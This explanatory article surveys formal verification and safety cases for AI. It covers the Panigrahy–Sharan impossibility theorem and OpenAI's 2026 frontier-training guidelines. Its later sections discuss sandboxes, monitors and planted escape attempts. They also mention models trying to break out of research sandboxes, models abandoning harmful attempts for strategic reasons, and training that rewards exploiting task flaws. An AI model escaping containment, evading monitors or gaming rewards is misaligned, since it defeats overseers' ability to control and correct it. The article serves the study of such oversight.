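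Reachability analysis can prove a property for a whole set of starting states, so a sensor only has to confirm that the system's real state is in that set, not measure it exactly. This works for a quadrotor, whose state is a dozen numbers. For a person, nobody knows which quantities make up the state, and a set broad enough to be sure of including the real person would probably also include people whom almost any message could mislead.

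Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools. The competition results showed that parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, but the conclusion is right for today's language models, since even the attempt to verify GPT-2 did not produce a sound proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose designing systems from the start so that their properties can be proved, which is also how the seL4 team avoided the limits of Rice's theorem. Omohundro mainly targets the infrastructure around AI, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak keys, and doesn't propose verifying the mind of a general AI. If AI systems can produce verified software cheaply, it could replace much of today's vulnerable code.

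Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours that, but doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some unverified networks will remain. Keeping AI as a tool doesn't solve this either, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. A proof checker between the network and its actions would block any step that violates a written rule, but it would let through harm that no rule describes. A hostile system might also build what it needs outside the protected infrastructure.

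AI is getting better at writing proofs, but the programme's hardest steps are building the models and writing the specifications, which come before the proofs. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing the kind of models required, so critics doubt that AI with expert-level ability would change much in the near term. AI far beyond human ability might, but the danger would already be here by then.

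Omohundro expects the opposite order, with automated proof becoming easy soon and making safety applications possible. The evidence so far supports the first part. Success rates on verified programming have risen fast, and ARIA dropped its machine-learning project partly because it expected the abilities to arrive anyway. No comparable measurement shows progress in writing world models. In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, from January 2026, Dalrymple says the science needed to rely on advanced systems is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and recommends controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.

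Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether the synthesiser they receive matches the one the proof describes. A factory defect or hidden component would make the proof irrelevant. The user of a chatbot on a remote server sees only text and cannot inspect the machine. Advocates propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that users can verify remotely that a machine is intact. Someone must still inspect the factory, with the maker's consent.

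Hatfield-Dodds's general objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why. The two approaches can support each other, because building a formal model requires people to write down their assumptions, which critics can then challenge, as happened with seL4. That benefit shrinks as the list of assumptions grows, and for a model of society the list might be too long for anyone to review.

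### The 2025 impossibility theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends heavily on how they define them:

- A system is safe if every answer it gives is correct. It may also answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
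- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always finish. We can write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "always finishes", G enters an endless loop. Otherwise G stops at once.

If A answered that G stops, the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives it. G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer, so A is not an AGI by the third definition.

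This version assumes that A is deterministic and always answers. Trust is then hardly necessary, since anyone can run G and watch it stop. Trust matters in the full proof, which also covers systems that use randomness or never answer. There, G takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's computation about P. If the record is valid and ends with "P always finishes", G runs P on the same two inputs and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise G stops. G now has infinitely many possible inputs, so running it cannot show that it always finishes. If A is safe, P finishes whenever a valid record ends that way, so G always finishes too.

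Suppose A declared that G always finishes. Someone could then give G its own code and the record of that declaration. G would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible, so G would never finish and the declaration would be false.

The theorem is valid, but it defines safety in terms of true and false answers. A system could meet this definition and still help someone build a weapon, while a household robot that never hurts anyone would count as unsafe if it got one date wrong. The definition of AGI is also strict, because missing a single problem disqualifies a system, and the problem missed here refers to the system itself. A second system that trusts A can prove that A's version of G finishes, but the same difficulty then arises with the second system's own version of G.

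People face the same problem. A program could ask a particular mathematician whether it will finish, then loop forever if she says yes. She cannot truthfully say yes, but a colleague who trusts her can prove that the program finishes. In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, the human has an extra premise, that A is safe. They don't claim that human reasoning escapes Gödel's limits. A could safely state the conditional "if I never make a false claim, G finishes", but the task allows only three answers, none of them conditional.

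They obtain similar results for planning, for finding paths in graphs, and for a weaker kind of safety that only requires stated probabilities to be accurate. They also say that looser definitions may be enough in practice. As with Rice's theorem, engineers can still prove properties of particular programs.

### Safety cases in place of proofs

AI developers currently have no proof that a frontier model is safe, and they have started to write safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

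A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and supplies evidence for each. A developer might argue that a training run will not damage outside systems because the sandbox blocks network access, a monitor catches attempts to escape, and staff can stop the run in time. A prover might verify the firewall rules behind the first claim, tests with planted escape attempts could give a statistical bound for the second, and drills might support the third. The step from these three claims to the broad one relies on the assumptions that no other route to damage exists and that the safeguards don't fail together. People have to judge that step in a safety case, whereas a checker would verify it in a deductive proof.

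On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of models inside or outside the company.

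The guidelines call for safeguards in the model's training, containment and monitoring. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that a second staff member must also write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. The company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that may invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

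Several of these requirements are ordinary software properties, which a symbolic prover could in principle certify. OpenAI doesn't propose such proofs. The table sorts a few of the requirements by the strongest evidence that seems possible.

| Requirement | Can it be a formula? | Strongest likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Yes, over timestamps and the state of the run | Proof about the control software |
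| Any senior reviewer can stop the run | Yes, as an access rule | Proof about the access policy |
| Nobody can alter the records of what agents did | Yes, as a rule that storage accepts each record once | Proof about the storage software, given assumptions about hardware |
| Automated graders never see the model's step-by-step reasoning | Yes, as a rule about where data may flow | Proof about the training software |
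| The monitor catches known kinds of misaligned action | Only relative to labelled examples | Statistical bound from planted cases |
| Training does not reward exploiting flaws in a task | No general formula | Reviews of tasks, graders and earlier runs |

The provable rows concern the systems around the model. Their proofs would hold for any model, but would be of little use if the monitor raised no alert. The last two rows concern the model's behaviour, where the evidence is weaker. For instance, a planted escape attempt may not resemble one that a more capable model would invent.

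OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced and acknowledges that they slow the release of models. The post also describes teams of OpenAI's strongest models trying to break out of its research sandboxes. A failed attempt is useful evidence about those models, but a later model may succeed.

thezvi calls the September guidelines a good list to aim for, and better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is the reliance on enumerating risks, since a list can leave out the risk that matters. Another is when an incident begins. On thezvi's view, a model that intends or attempts something harmful should trigger an investigation even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. An attempt that a safeguard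 blocks leaves a record in a log. For intent, investigators have no agreed predicate to apply, only the model's written reasoning and their own judgement.
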